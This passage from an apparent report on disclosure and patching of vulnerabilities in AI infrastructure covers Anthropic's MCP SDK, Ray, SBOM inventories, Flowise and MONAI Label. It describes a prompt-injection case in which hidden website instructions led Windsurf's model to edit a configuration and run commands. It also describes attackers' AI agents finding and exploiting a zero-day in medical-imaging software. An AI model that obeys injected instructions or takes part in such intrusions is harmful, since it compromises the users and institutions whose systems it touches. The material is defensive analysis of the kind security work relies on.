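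In another dispute, Anthropic still maintained the code but didn't agree that it had a vulnerability. An application can connect to an MCP server on the same machine through STDIO, a method named after the standard input and output that programs use to exchange text. The application reads a configuration that names a program and its arguments. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that developers use to add MCP to their products, then starts that program.

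The SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but by then the command has already run. This is harmless when a developer writes the configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several products in which somebody else could change it:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, accepted a new configuration from anyone who could reach it, without a login. OX found more than 915 installations on the public internet.
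- Letta's website offered users only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones. OX's researchers altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
- In Windsurf, an AI coding tool, hidden instructions on a website could make the model edit the configuration file on the developer's computer. The new command then ran without another click.

OX suggested that Anthropic restrict the SDK to commands the developer had listed in advance, or make developers who wanted to allow any command switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. Anthropic declined and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)*, from another security company, Zealynx, adds that Anthropic considered developers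 responsible for checking the input.

A software developer who commented on the Tom's Hardware article made a good case for Anthropic. The feature exists to start programs, and an attacker who can persuade someone to install a malicious MCP server can put the harmful code in the server itself. Restricting the command that starts the server would then achieve nothing. This argument fits one of OX's tests, in which its researchers got a harmless package into nine of 11 public collections of MCP servers.

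It applies less well to LangFlow and Letta, where an outsider shouldn't have been able to start any program. Their developers could have prevented this without Anthropic's help, but they might have noticed the danger sooner if the SDK had required them to switch on an "unsafe" setting. Requiring that setting seems better than a simple list of permitted programs. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had such a list, and OX got around it in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. However, the setting would break products that legitimately let users choose a command until their developers changed them.

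The CVE IDs went to the products built on the SDK. This fits the CVE rule that a product gets its own ID if it uses another product's functions insecurely and a secure way to use them exists. A secure way exists here because the developer can write the command and prevent anyone else from changing it.

Each affected product needed its own report and repair. OX made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVE IDs. By the time Tom's Hardware covered the findings in April 2026, LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623) and Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) had patches. The Windsurf vulnerability (CVE-2026-30615) was still listed only as "reported", as were those in GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, LangChain-Chatchat and DocsGPT. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge OX's report, despite repeated attempts to reach them.

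OX's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers measure how widely MCP is used, not how many systems an attacker could take over. Many of those systems probably don't let outsiders change the configuration. Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but still maintained the SDKs in April, so Anthropic would still have to make the repair.

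### Ray and its trusted network

The longest of these disputes concerns Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray's dashboard accepts programs, called jobs, to run on the cluster. For years it could not check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on those machines.

In November 2023, several groups of researchers published five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the missing authentication check. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run the code people send it, so someone with permission to use the dashboard gains nothing by running code through it. It says operators should protect the cluster by keeping untrusted machines off its network.

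Anyscale also feared that authentication, a check on who is making a request, would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security. But it recognised in 2023 that a second layer of protection could be useful, and promised to add authentication in a future release. Ray now offers it through a token, a shared secret that works like a password. Anyscale's concern has some merit, because the token never expires and travels unencrypted over an ordinary HTTP connection, according to Ray's documentation. An operator who relied on the token and put the dashboard on the open internet could still lose control of the cluster to an eavesdropper.

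Many operators didn't keep Ray on a protected network. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported in March 2024 that attackers were using exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters also held database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay and traced it to September 2023, before the CVE record existed. The evidence for that date is thin, since it shows only that an address the attackers used was already accepting connections. The first mining program Oligo noticed dated from February 2024.

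Operators were only partly to blame. Ray's security page told them to isolate the cluster, but Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged them to open the dashboard on all network interfaces. A user who followed the Kubernetes guide without reading the security page could easily have exposed the cluster.

Anyscale responded quickly to the attacks with a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. The company's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the affected clusters as misconfigured and noted that Anyscale's hosted version of Ray already had authentication.

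*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign in November 2025. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread their programs to every machine in a cluster, used only about 60% of the processing power to avoid attention, and shut down rival attackers' mining programs. Ray still had no fixed version. A conference abstract published by OWASP (2026) described the campaign as active and growing in June.

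It is hard to tell how many clusters are in danger. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand in Oligo's first study, but some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found only 315 affected machines at around the time of that first study (*March 28, 2024*, 2024). The counts probably differ because the methods did, so the real growth may have been much smaller than it appears.

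### Ray adds authentication

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its second report, Anyscale announced token authentication for Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Anyscale released it in version 2.52.0 on 26 November, almost exactly two years after promising it, but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a separate vulnerability with a severity of 9.3.

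A related vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, makes Anyscale's original position harder to defend, because it could be exploited even if developers kept Ray off the internet, as Anyscale advised. If a developer running Ray on their own computer opened a malicious page in Firefox or Safari, the page could trick the browser into treating the attacker's site and the local copy of Ray as the same website. The page could then submit a job to Ray and take control of the computer.

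Ray's maintainers fixed CVE-2025-62593 in version 2.52.0 with better checks on requests from browsers. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520*, attributes the vulnerability to the project's "longstanding" decision not to authenticate users. Saglam (2026) agreed in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that an authentication token would stop this kind of attack. CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

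Authentication is gradually becoming the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that a script starts on the user's own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In late November 2026, the current release on PyPI was 2.60.1, so an operator with a cluster of several machines still had to create a token, copy it to each machine and turn authentication on.

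Anyscale's argument was sound for a well-isolated cluster, and adding authentication to a system with many communicating parts can break existing installations. But the company knew by March 2024 that attackers were exploiting clusters whose operators hadn't isolated them. It took another 20 months to add built-in authentication, and longer to begin turning it on by default.

### What scanners learned from a disputed record

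A "disputed" tag on a CVE record means that someone contests the record. The CVE Program doesn't decide who is right. Maintainers need some way to object, as the false SQLite records of July 2026 showed, but the tag can also make a real danger harder to find. Oligo reported in 2024 that many scanners ignored disputed records and that OSV's database didn't contain CVE-2023-48022. Oligo sells tools that detect attacks on running software, so it benefits from showing that scanners miss things, but the records give some support to its criticism.

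OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified in October 2026, still carries the tag and lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that relied on this entry would miss version 2.7.0, which came between them and also lacked authentication. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, covers every version up to 2.49.2, but GitHub didn't review that advisory until September 2025, 22 months after publication. The main Python advisory database added the same range only in June 2026, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026). OSV's *ECHO-de8f-2ad3-e61d* (2026) shows that the software supplier Echo withdrew its entry the day it appeared, citing Anyscale's dispute.

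Only Echo's withdrawn entry covers version 2.51.1, although authentication wasn't available until 2.52.0. The upper limit of 2.49.2 may have been the newest version when GitHub reviewed its advisory. A scanner could still flag 2.51.1 because of the browser vulnerability, and the operator might then upgrade to 2.60.1. The alert would disappear, but a cluster of several machines could remain open to anyone on its network if the operator hadn't turned on authentication.

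A version number is a poor test for this problem because the danger depends on the cluster's settings and on who can reach it. Anyscale's tool, which checks for open network ports, is a better test. Scanners could also help by showing disputed records with the maintainer's objection and letting the operator decide. The description in NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* already contains most of what an operator needs, including Anyscale's position and the option of using tokens, but an operator whose scanner hides the record has little reason to look it up.

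A vendor that defends its design can still publish an advisory about using it safely. The advisory would list the dangerous settings, how to check for them, and every version that lacks the safer option. This would warn operators without requiring the vendor to concede that its design is faulty.

### What an end-of-support notice should contain

A maintainer who stops supporting a project can do something similar with an end-of-support notice. The table shows what a responsible notice would contain and how it might have looked for the Postgres MCP server.

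| Part of the notice | What users need to know | Possible wording for the Postgres server |
|---|---|---|
| End date | The last day on which maintainers will fix vulnerabilities | "We will release no fixes after 29 May 2025" |
| Known unpatched vulnerabilities | Which versions have them, what an attacker could do, and any CVE IDs | "Version 0.6.2 and earlier can allow changes to the database despite the read-only setting" |
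| Replacement | A maintained alternative, or a statement that none exists | "Zed's fork, version 0.1.4, contains a repair for this vulnerability" |
| Package-registry warning | The same information wherever people install the software | A message on npm and Docker Hub with a link to the full notice |
| Contact for a successor | Whom to ask about taking over the project or passing on new reports | An address that somebody will continue to read |

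Maintainers should announce the end date in advance. An organisation that first hears about it on the day support stops has to find and test a replacement while running unsupported software. Maintainers could also use the notice period to publish fixes they have already finished, which would have left one fewer vulnerability to list for the Postgres server.

A maintainer may find the list of vulnerabilities the most uncomfortable part to publish, because attackers will read it too. But finders publicly described the problems in all three of Anthropic's servers within a few months. A maintainer who omits a known vulnerability mostly keeps it from users who don't follow security research. The maintainer should also publish the list in a format that scanners can read, such as a CSAF file, and mark each vulnerability as one that won't be fixed.

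A replacement fork may fix the vulnerability now but have no more support next year than the original project. Embrace The Red recommends using MCP servers made by the company whose product they connect to, such as Slack's own server for Slack, because that company is more likely to keep providing security patches. This wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to connect to SQLite if SQLite's developers offered no such server.

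The registry warning matters because people who install a package through an automated system may never visit its GitHub page. They may not read the installation messages either, which could partly explain why downloads of the Postgres server continued after its deprecation. Removing the package would get their attention, but it could break working products without notice.

The contact lets a volunteer or company offer to continue the work. Datadog's engineer had to approach Zed separately, and Zed's repair reached only people who used Zed's package. A successor who took over the original package name could have sent the repair to everyone who updated. The maintainer would have to choose a successor carefully, since anyone with that access could also send malicious code to the same users. If nobody suitable comes forward, the contact can at least add newly reported vulnerabilities to the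 notice.

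## Inventory, ownership and internal reporting in the organisation that runs the system

An advisory or end-of-support notice protects no one until somebody at the deploying organisation matches it to a particular machine. To do that, the organisation needs to know whether it runs the affected product, where it runs it, and who is authorised to change it.

Suppose the insurer's security team reads about a vulnerability in vLLM. If nobody knows that the claims assistant uses vLLM, the team closes the advisory without acting. If the team knows about the main servers but not about a copy that a contractor set up for testing, it repairs the main servers and leaves the copy exposed. And if nobody has decided who can approve a restart, the repair may wait for weeks even though everyone agrees it is necessary.

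Sometimes only a supplier knows whether a system depends on a vulnerable package. In March 2026 attackers released a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool. It was available for 40 minutes, but the AI data provider Mercor installed it and later reported a breach. As Hinton (2026) points out in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, Mercor's customers hadn't chosen the package themselves. They could only ask Mercor whether it used LiteLLM, and Mercor needed its own inventory to answer.

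### What the inventory should contain

An ordinary list of purchased software will probably miss several parts of an AI system.

| Part | What to record | What the organisation can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Publisher, exact revision, hash, and any model they derive from | Whether a warning about this file, or the original model, applies |
| Serving software | Version, source, and the features in use | Whether the affected versions and attack conditions match |
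| Libraries | Every package and version, including packages inside other packages | Whether a vulnerable library is present under another product's name |
| MCP servers | Package and version, or the operator if someone else runs the server | Whether the project still has support, and who could change it |
| Prompts | Full text, with a dated history | Whether a problem began when somebody edited the prompt |
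| Permissions | What the agent can read, what it can do, and which actions need approval | How much damage an attack could cause |
| Hosted models | Provider, full model name, settings and dates of use | Whether the organisation used the model while it had a problem |

Every entry also needs a location, an owner, the people who may change the component, and the date of the last check. The owner will often not be one of the people who can make changes. At the insurer, the head of claims might decide what the assistant is for, while only the engineers who run the servers can replace vLLM. The inventory should also name deputies for both roles, so that someone can handle an advisory published while the usual person is on holiday.

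The organisation should also keep old entries, because it may discover a problem months after people were affected. According to FedScoop, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had no way to identify records that staff created with AI, so it couldn't check them for safety problems later. If the insurer stored the model name and prompt version with every summary the assistant wrote, it could find the claims that a faulty version had handled.

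Building such an inventory takes more than asking staff once a year what they use. Software can list the packages on the organisation's own machines, network logs can show connections to outside model providers, and a check at the time of purchase can catch products that contain AI. All of these methods would miss a tool that an employee uses on a personal phone, and this kind of use may be common. *The AI Security Gap*, by the professional association ISACA, reports that 90% of respondents to a 2026 ISACA poll believed that employees in their organisation used AI.

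### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. Suppliers can send one with a product, and an organisation can generate one for software it builds itself.

CISA and 17 partner agencies jointly produced the current official guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a 2021 US government document and doesn't create any legal requirement. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hashing method, and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when, and with what tool.

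The agencies also want the list to be complete, so that recipients can conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. A single missing library could give them false confidence, so the SBOM's author should mark any missing information as unknown, or as withheld if they have chosen not to share it. Each new version of the software needs a new SBOM.

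A footnote in the guidance suggests listing copied code, which caused much of the trouble in the ShadowMQ case, as if it were a local fork of the original project. If SGLang's developers had listed the file they adapted from vLLM this way, anyone searching for vLLM would also have found SGLang. However, this method depends on developers remembering to record what they copy.

The two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe AI systems. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a model card attached, and a training dataset is a component of type "data". *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking AI SBOMs automatically, uses these types. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. An organisation can use either format if its scanner can read it.

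CISA's guidance leaves AI-specific contents to another voluntary document, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. It lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the SBOM should give a hash and describe the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. With this information from its suppliers, the insurer could check whether a warning about a base model applied to any product it had bought. The SBOM should also link to the producer's security.txt file.

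The G7 elements cover less of what the insurer needs to know about its agent. The working group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide or do by itself, which could help people judge the impact of an attack, but left it out. It mentions access controls only as an example of a security measure. No element covers the standing prompt or the person responsible for the system at the deploying organisation. The insurer would have to add these to its own inventory.

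Hosted models are hard to list in either format. The agencies note that cloud services change so often that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The insurer may be able to record only a hosted model's name, provider and dates, and have to mark the rest, including the hash, as unknown.

### Matching an advisory to a sample entry

Suppose the insurer's assistant also reads photographs of damaged cars, and its engineers have modified vLLM to handle very large photographs. They call their private fork "claims-serve". An entry for the assistant might have looked like this at the end of January 2026. The details are invented.

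| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assistant, release 12 |
| Model weights | claims-model 4, hash recorded; fine-tuned in-house from a downloaded model, with its revision and hash also recorded |
| Serving software | claims-serve 2.3, a private fork of vLLM 0.13.0; accepts text and images |
| Libraries | 214 packages, listed in the attached SBOM |
| MCP servers | Claims connector 1.3, run in-house; email connector, run by the email provider, version unknown |
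| Hosted model | Provider's full model name; in use since 3 November 2025 |
| Prompt | Version 31, last changed on 9 January |
| Permissions | Can read claims and photographs and draft emails; a person must approve each email |
| Location | Two production servers and one test server |
| Owner | Head of claims; deputy, claims operations manager |
| Who may change it | Platform engineers for the servers; data scientists for the weights and prompt |
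| Who may switch it off | Security officer on duty |
| Last checked | 30 January 2026 |

The record for CVE-2026-22778, the invalid-image vulnerability in vLLM, appeared on 2 February. The vulnerability affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

A scanner that looked only for a package called "vllm" would find nothing on the insurer's servers, because the engineers renamed their fork. The SBOM can prevent this by naming the original project. In CycloneDX, the relevant part would look roughly like this:

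```json
{
  "type": "application",
  "name": "claims-serve",
  "version": "2.3",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "library",
        "name": "vllm",
        "version": "0.13.0",
        "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.13.0"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A search for the original package now leads to claims-serve, and 0.13.0 is within the affected range. The entry shows that the software accepts images, so the attack conditions probably apply too. It lists three servers to repair, including the test server. The platform engineers may make the change, and the head of claims is the contact for an interruption. The security team can also use the library list to see which JPEG2000 decoder the servers have, since the attacker needs a second vulnerability in the decoder to take control.

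Installing vLLM 0.14.1 would remove the engineers' changes, so they could copy the fix into their fork and release it as claims-serve 2.4. The SBOM would still list 0.13.0 as the ancestor, so a scanner would keep flagging the vulnerability. The insurer could stop these alerts by writing a VEX statement that marks version 2.4 as "fixed", as a commercial vendor would. It should first test the repaired fork against the attack, because nobody outside the company will check it.

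### When the organisation is its own vendor

vLLM's maintainers can warn people about the code that the insurer copied from them, but no outside body will issue an advisory about the insurer's own changes. The same is true of its fine-tuned model and its agent. The publisher of the base model wouldn't know if the fine-tuned version had started to repeat claimants' addresses from its training examples. An outside researcher is also unlikely to find a mistake that lets the agent skip the approval step for emails, because the researcher has no copy of the agent to examine.

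It may be unclear who is responsible for such a flaw. Bieringer and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to get the right party to take ownership of an AI vulnerability. They are mainly concerned with reporting between organisations, but the same problem can arise within one. The data scientists might suspect the serving software, while the platform engineers suspect the prompt and the claims department assumes that somebody in IT is dealing with it. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that finding the right product or engineering team for a report gets difficult as the number of reports grows.

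The insurer therefore needs a small version of a vendor's reporting process. A claims handler might open a summary and see the address of a customer unrelated to the claim. The handler should be able to report this, ideally through a link next to the assistant's answer that attaches the conversation, the time and the versions in use. Staff shouldn't have to decide whether they have found a vulnerability or an ordinary error. They also need to know that they won't get into trouble for reporting something the assistant did while they were using it. Outsiders can write to the address the insurer publishes for security reports, and reports from staff and outsiders should reach the same person.

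That person is the triage owner, who reads each report, decides how urgent it is and gives it to a team that can investigate. The triage owner needs the authority to make another team investigate, but doesn't need to be able to repair the model. If the data scientists conclude that the fault isn't in their model, they should return the report to the triage owner with their evidence instead of closing it. A small company could give this job to someone who also does other work, as long as that person has a deputy.

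The assistant may continue to show people's addresses to strangers while a team investigates, so somebody on duty must be able to switch it off without permission from the department that relies on it. It helps if they can turn off one part at a time, since removing access to old claims might stop the leak and leave the rest working. The claims department needs a way to work without the assistant, and the insurer should practise the switch-off in advance. Some switch-offs will turn out to have been false alarms, and if the duty officer is blamed for one, the next officer will probably hesitate.

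The insurer also has to tell its users, since no vendor will write an advisory for them. An internal notice can be brief:

> **Notice 7: claims assistant, releases 11 and 12.** Between 9 January and 4 February, some summaries included details from unrelated claims. We have turned off access to old claims. If you sent a customer a letter based on a summary from this period, check it for other people's details and tell the privacy team about any you find. We will update this notice by noon tomorrow.

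The notice has its own number so people can refer to it later, and it includes instructions on what to do about work they have already finished. Teams that have built on the same model should also receive it, and the inventory identifies them.

Finally, the insurer may decide to leave a weakness in place. For example, its model may still occasionally follow a hidden instruction, but the insurer may consider the approval step for emails sufficient protection. It should record the weakness, the reason for leaving it, the compensating control, the manager who accepted the risk and the date the decision expires. The record should also state what would reopen the decision before then. If somebody later proposed letting the assistant send emails without approval, the record would show that the insurer had accepted the risk because of the approval step.

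### How often these pieces are missing

The most detailed evidence comes from audits of US government agencies. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examines all 82 AI uses that the US Department of Agriculture had listed as operational. The department's rules require a senior official to authorise each system and accept its risk before it goes into operation. Of the 82, 73 (89%) had no such authorisation and were missing from the department's security inventory. Two of the other nine lacked the required documents in that inventory.

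The true total may be higher than 82. The department compiled its list by asking the people responsible for AI projects to report them once a year, so the inspectors couldn't verify that the list was complete. The department agreed with the findings and promised a checklist for all technology purchases and a process for reviewing authorisations whenever somebody adds AI to a system.

Internal reporting was the weaker point at the VA. In January 2026 its inspector general found that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). In June the inspector general reported that the VA also did not centrally select or evaluate the prompts that clinical staff used with its chat tools (VA OIG, 2026). The VA had no AI-specific way to report safety problems in documents written with AI, according to VA OIG's summary. The inspectors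 were concerned with patient safety, so their findings cover flaws in the broad sense, but a leak of patient data would need a similar reporting route.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the tax agency's AI inventory was incomplete. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one.

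Four agencies can't represent all organisations, and auditors may choose agencies where they expect problems. But the standard they applied was also fairly low. A federal AI inventory lists uses, such as "answers taxpayers' questions", rather than software components. An agency could pass with a complete and accurate list of uses without knowing which of them depended on vLLM.

Most surveys of private companies come from firms that sell a related product. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, published *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI*. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a survey by the research group Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells tools for managing access. *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) covers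 a survey by Chainguard, which sells software that it keeps patched.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larridin | More than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees | Whether the company has a complete inventory of the AI applications in use | 38% have one |
| Larridin | The same | The main barrier to measuring AI performance | 58.2% cited unclear or fragmented ownership |
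| Saviynt | 235 heads of security and other senior security leaders at large enterprises | Whether AI tools can access core business systems, and whether the company governs that access effectively | 71% have such tools; 16% govern the access effectively |
| Chainguard | 1,300 cybersecurity leaders | Whether the organisation knowingly leaves high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities unpatched "at least sometimes" | 66% at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion; 27% at those below $250 million |

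Larridin's 38% is probably too high an estimate of the share of companies with a complete inventory. Leaders can only count the applications they know about, and the Department of Agriculture couldn't show that its list was complete. The ownership figure is about performance, so it is only indirect evidence about security, but a company that can't say who is responsible for an AI tool's results may also not know who should patch it.

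Chainguard's question covered all software, not only AI. The difference between large and small companies may partly reflect the wording, since a company with thousands of systems has many more chances to leave something unpatched "at least sometimes". The reasons larger companies cited most often were disruption to their operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), and either could be a sensible reason to leave a particular vulnerability in place. The survey results don't show how many of these companies recorded who had accepted the risk and for how long.

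Orca Security analysed data from its customers' cloud systems in research covering more than 1,200 organisations. Of the organisations that used AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability in those packages, up from 62% in Orca's earlier report (Tarre, 2026, *Most AI cloud vulnerabilities remain unpatched, Orca says*). Orca also reported that 99.9% of alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix remained unpatched (Help Net Security, 2026, *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched*). This figure is a share of alerts rather than organisations, and one old library on a thousand machines could produce a thousand alerts, so a few neglected packages might account for much of the total.

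### Black Kite's scan of AI suppliers

Black Kite, a company that sells risk ratings of suppliers, published the largest of these studies in November 2026. It scanned 18,160 suppliers whose main product is based on AI and found at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200. The rate was close to one in three for every type of AI company. The scan also found that 9.8% had a vulnerability that attackers are known to have used. Among the suppliers with a recorded headcount, nearly half have ten or fewer employees.

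Black Kite scanned the companies from the outside and compared the software versions it found with lists of critical vulnerabilities. It didn't test whether an attacker could exploit those vulnerabilities. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's chief research and intelligence officer, told Hinton that each result is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". One reason is that a supplier can copy a fix into an old version without changing the version number, as the insurer might with its fork of vLLM.

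Black Kite checked one vulnerability more closely. Rapid Reset lets an attacker overload a web server, but only if the server has a particular web protocol, HTTP/2, switched on. Version numbers suggested that 2,902 companies were vulnerable. Black Kite then tested for the protocol:

| Result of the test | Companies |
|---|---|
| Protocol on, exposure confirmed | 963 |
| Protocol off on every system checked | 1,059 |
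| Behind a content delivery network, so impossible to verify | 880 |

Of the 2,022 companies that Black Kite could check, only 48% were exposed, which shows that matching versions alone can greatly overstate the number of exposed companies. This doesn't justify halving the 34.2%, because many critical vulnerabilities don't depend on a setting that people commonly turn off. Dikbiyik called Rapid Reset "the stricter case" and didn't describe a similar test for the others. Excluding Rapid Reset also lowers the share of companies with vulnerabilities known to be used in attacks from 9.8% to 5.5%.

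The scan may also have missed vulnerabilities, because an outsider can't see serving software on a private network or most of the libraries inside a product. Some of the vulnerabilities Black Kite did find may be in a supplier's ordinary website and have little to do with its AI product.

Black Kite has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the continuous supplier monitoring that it recommends to companies, and some cyber insurers use its scores to decide whom to cover. In its favour, it published the Rapid Reset test even though the result cut its own count by two-thirds.

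The study doesn't show why the software was unpatched. A supplier with ten employees may not know it runs the vulnerable version, or it may know and have decided to delay the patch. If Black Kite flagged the company behind the insurer's email connector, the insurer could ask that company for the exact build, an SBOM and a VEX statement, and replace "version unknown" in its inventory with the actual version.

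## Responding to an advisory, with or without a patch

A company still running a vulnerable version may be a day away from replacing it, or may never have heard of the problem. An organisation can see where its own time goes by dividing the exposure window into five parts. Time to notice runs from the advisory's publication until someone who could act has read it. Time to match ends when the organisation knows which of its machines have the problem. Time to decide ends when someone with authority chooses a response. Time to apply ends when that response is in place on every affected machine, and time to verify ends when a test shows that it works.

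Suppose the insurer takes 20 hours to notice an advisory for its serving software, three days to find the affected servers, six days to agree on a time for the restart, two hours to install the fix and another day to test it. The response takes almost 11 days, and a faster way of installing software would save at most two hours. An attacker could get in during the first ten days, before the fix is installed. The engineers could end most of the danger after about four days by blocking outside access to the servers as soon as they find them, without waiting for managers to agree on the restart.

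### Flowise and LMDeploy

In September 2025 the maintainers of the agent builder Flowise released version 3.0.6, which fixed a vulnerability with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The vulnerability was in the part of Flowise that connects agents to MCP servers of the user's choice, and it let an attacker run code on the Flowise server. Seven months later, in April 2026, researchers confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. Münch writes in *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise* that between 12,000 and 15,000 publicly reachable Flowise servers were still unpatched. Münch is a co-founder of Mondoo, which sells tools for fixing vulnerabilities.

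Installing and testing an update might take days or weeks, so it can't explain most of a seven-month delay. Most of the delay must have come from earlier steps, but an outside scan can't show which ones. Some operators may never have seen the advisory. Others may have forgotten they had Flowise, which Münch says people adopted for rapid prototyping. Prototypes often have no owner once the project ends.

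The number of servers is less certain than the dates. Münch doesn't explain how the scan separated patched servers from unpatched ones, and Black Kite's test of Rapid Reset showed how far a count can fall when someone checks it. He also doesn't say how many servers were updated, so readers can't tell whether the slow operators were typical.

LMDeploy, another program for serving models, had the opposite problem, because attackers reportedly began exploiting CVE-2026-33626 within hours of its disclosure. Early reports like this often come from decoy servers, which show that attackers are trying a vulnerability but not that they have broken into a real system. Even so, the first attack could come before an operator has noticed the advisory. A team that checks for advisories every weekday morning will take 12 hours on average to notice one published between Monday's check and Friday's, and three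 days to notice one published just after Friday's check.

LMDeploy may not be unusual. According to figures from the security company Checkmarx, cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. Some of that fall may reflect changes in what researchers can detect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. No organisation can rely on a person reading and approving every advisory within hours. For vulnerabilities like LMDeploy's, it matters more whether strangers could reach the server.

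### MONAI Label

MONAI Label is an open-source server that uses AI models to help doctors and researchers outline organs and tumours on medical scans. Attackers found a vulnerability in it before its maintainers did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | A campaign of about 48 hours against universities in East Asia begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' control server open to the internet |
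| 19 October | MONAI Label's maintainers add a fix to the public source code |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish an advisory, with no fixed version to install |
| 20 November | The CVE record appears, and Amazon publishes its account of the attacks |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which contains the fix |
| 23 November | CISA adds the vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |
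| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 fixes two more critical vulnerabilities |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

The attackers used Cairn, an open-source system in which AI agents test a network's defences. They gave the agents a list of university servers and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. Most attempts failed. According to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agents also tried Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability from 2021, and failed.

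On MONAI Label, the agents went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The program stored each uploaded image under a name the sender supplied, without checking whether the name led outside the storage folder. By default, it didn't require a login. In a later session, the agents planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then used a training feature to start Python. This gave them root access, or complete control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) notes that the result on another server would depend on the permissions of the program's account.

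Amazon didn't name the product. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, infers that it was MONAI Label, because the maintainers' advisory credits Amazon's disclosure account. That seems right, since the CVE record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), also dates the first attacks to September.

None of the five parts explains what happened to the university. The attacks began 71 days before the advisory and 75 days before a fixed release, so even an operator who responded to everything immediately would have been too late. The exposure window excludes this period because it starts when a vulnerability becomes public.

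For everyone else, the window opened on 18 November at the latest. A careful attacker could have opened it a month earlier by working out what the public fix of 19 October repaired. Operators were much less likely to notice that fix, because it had no advisory attached. Scanners that depend on CVE IDs had no ID to match until two days after the advisory. No fixed version was available until 22 November, so operators who noticed the advisory at once could only apply temporary protection.

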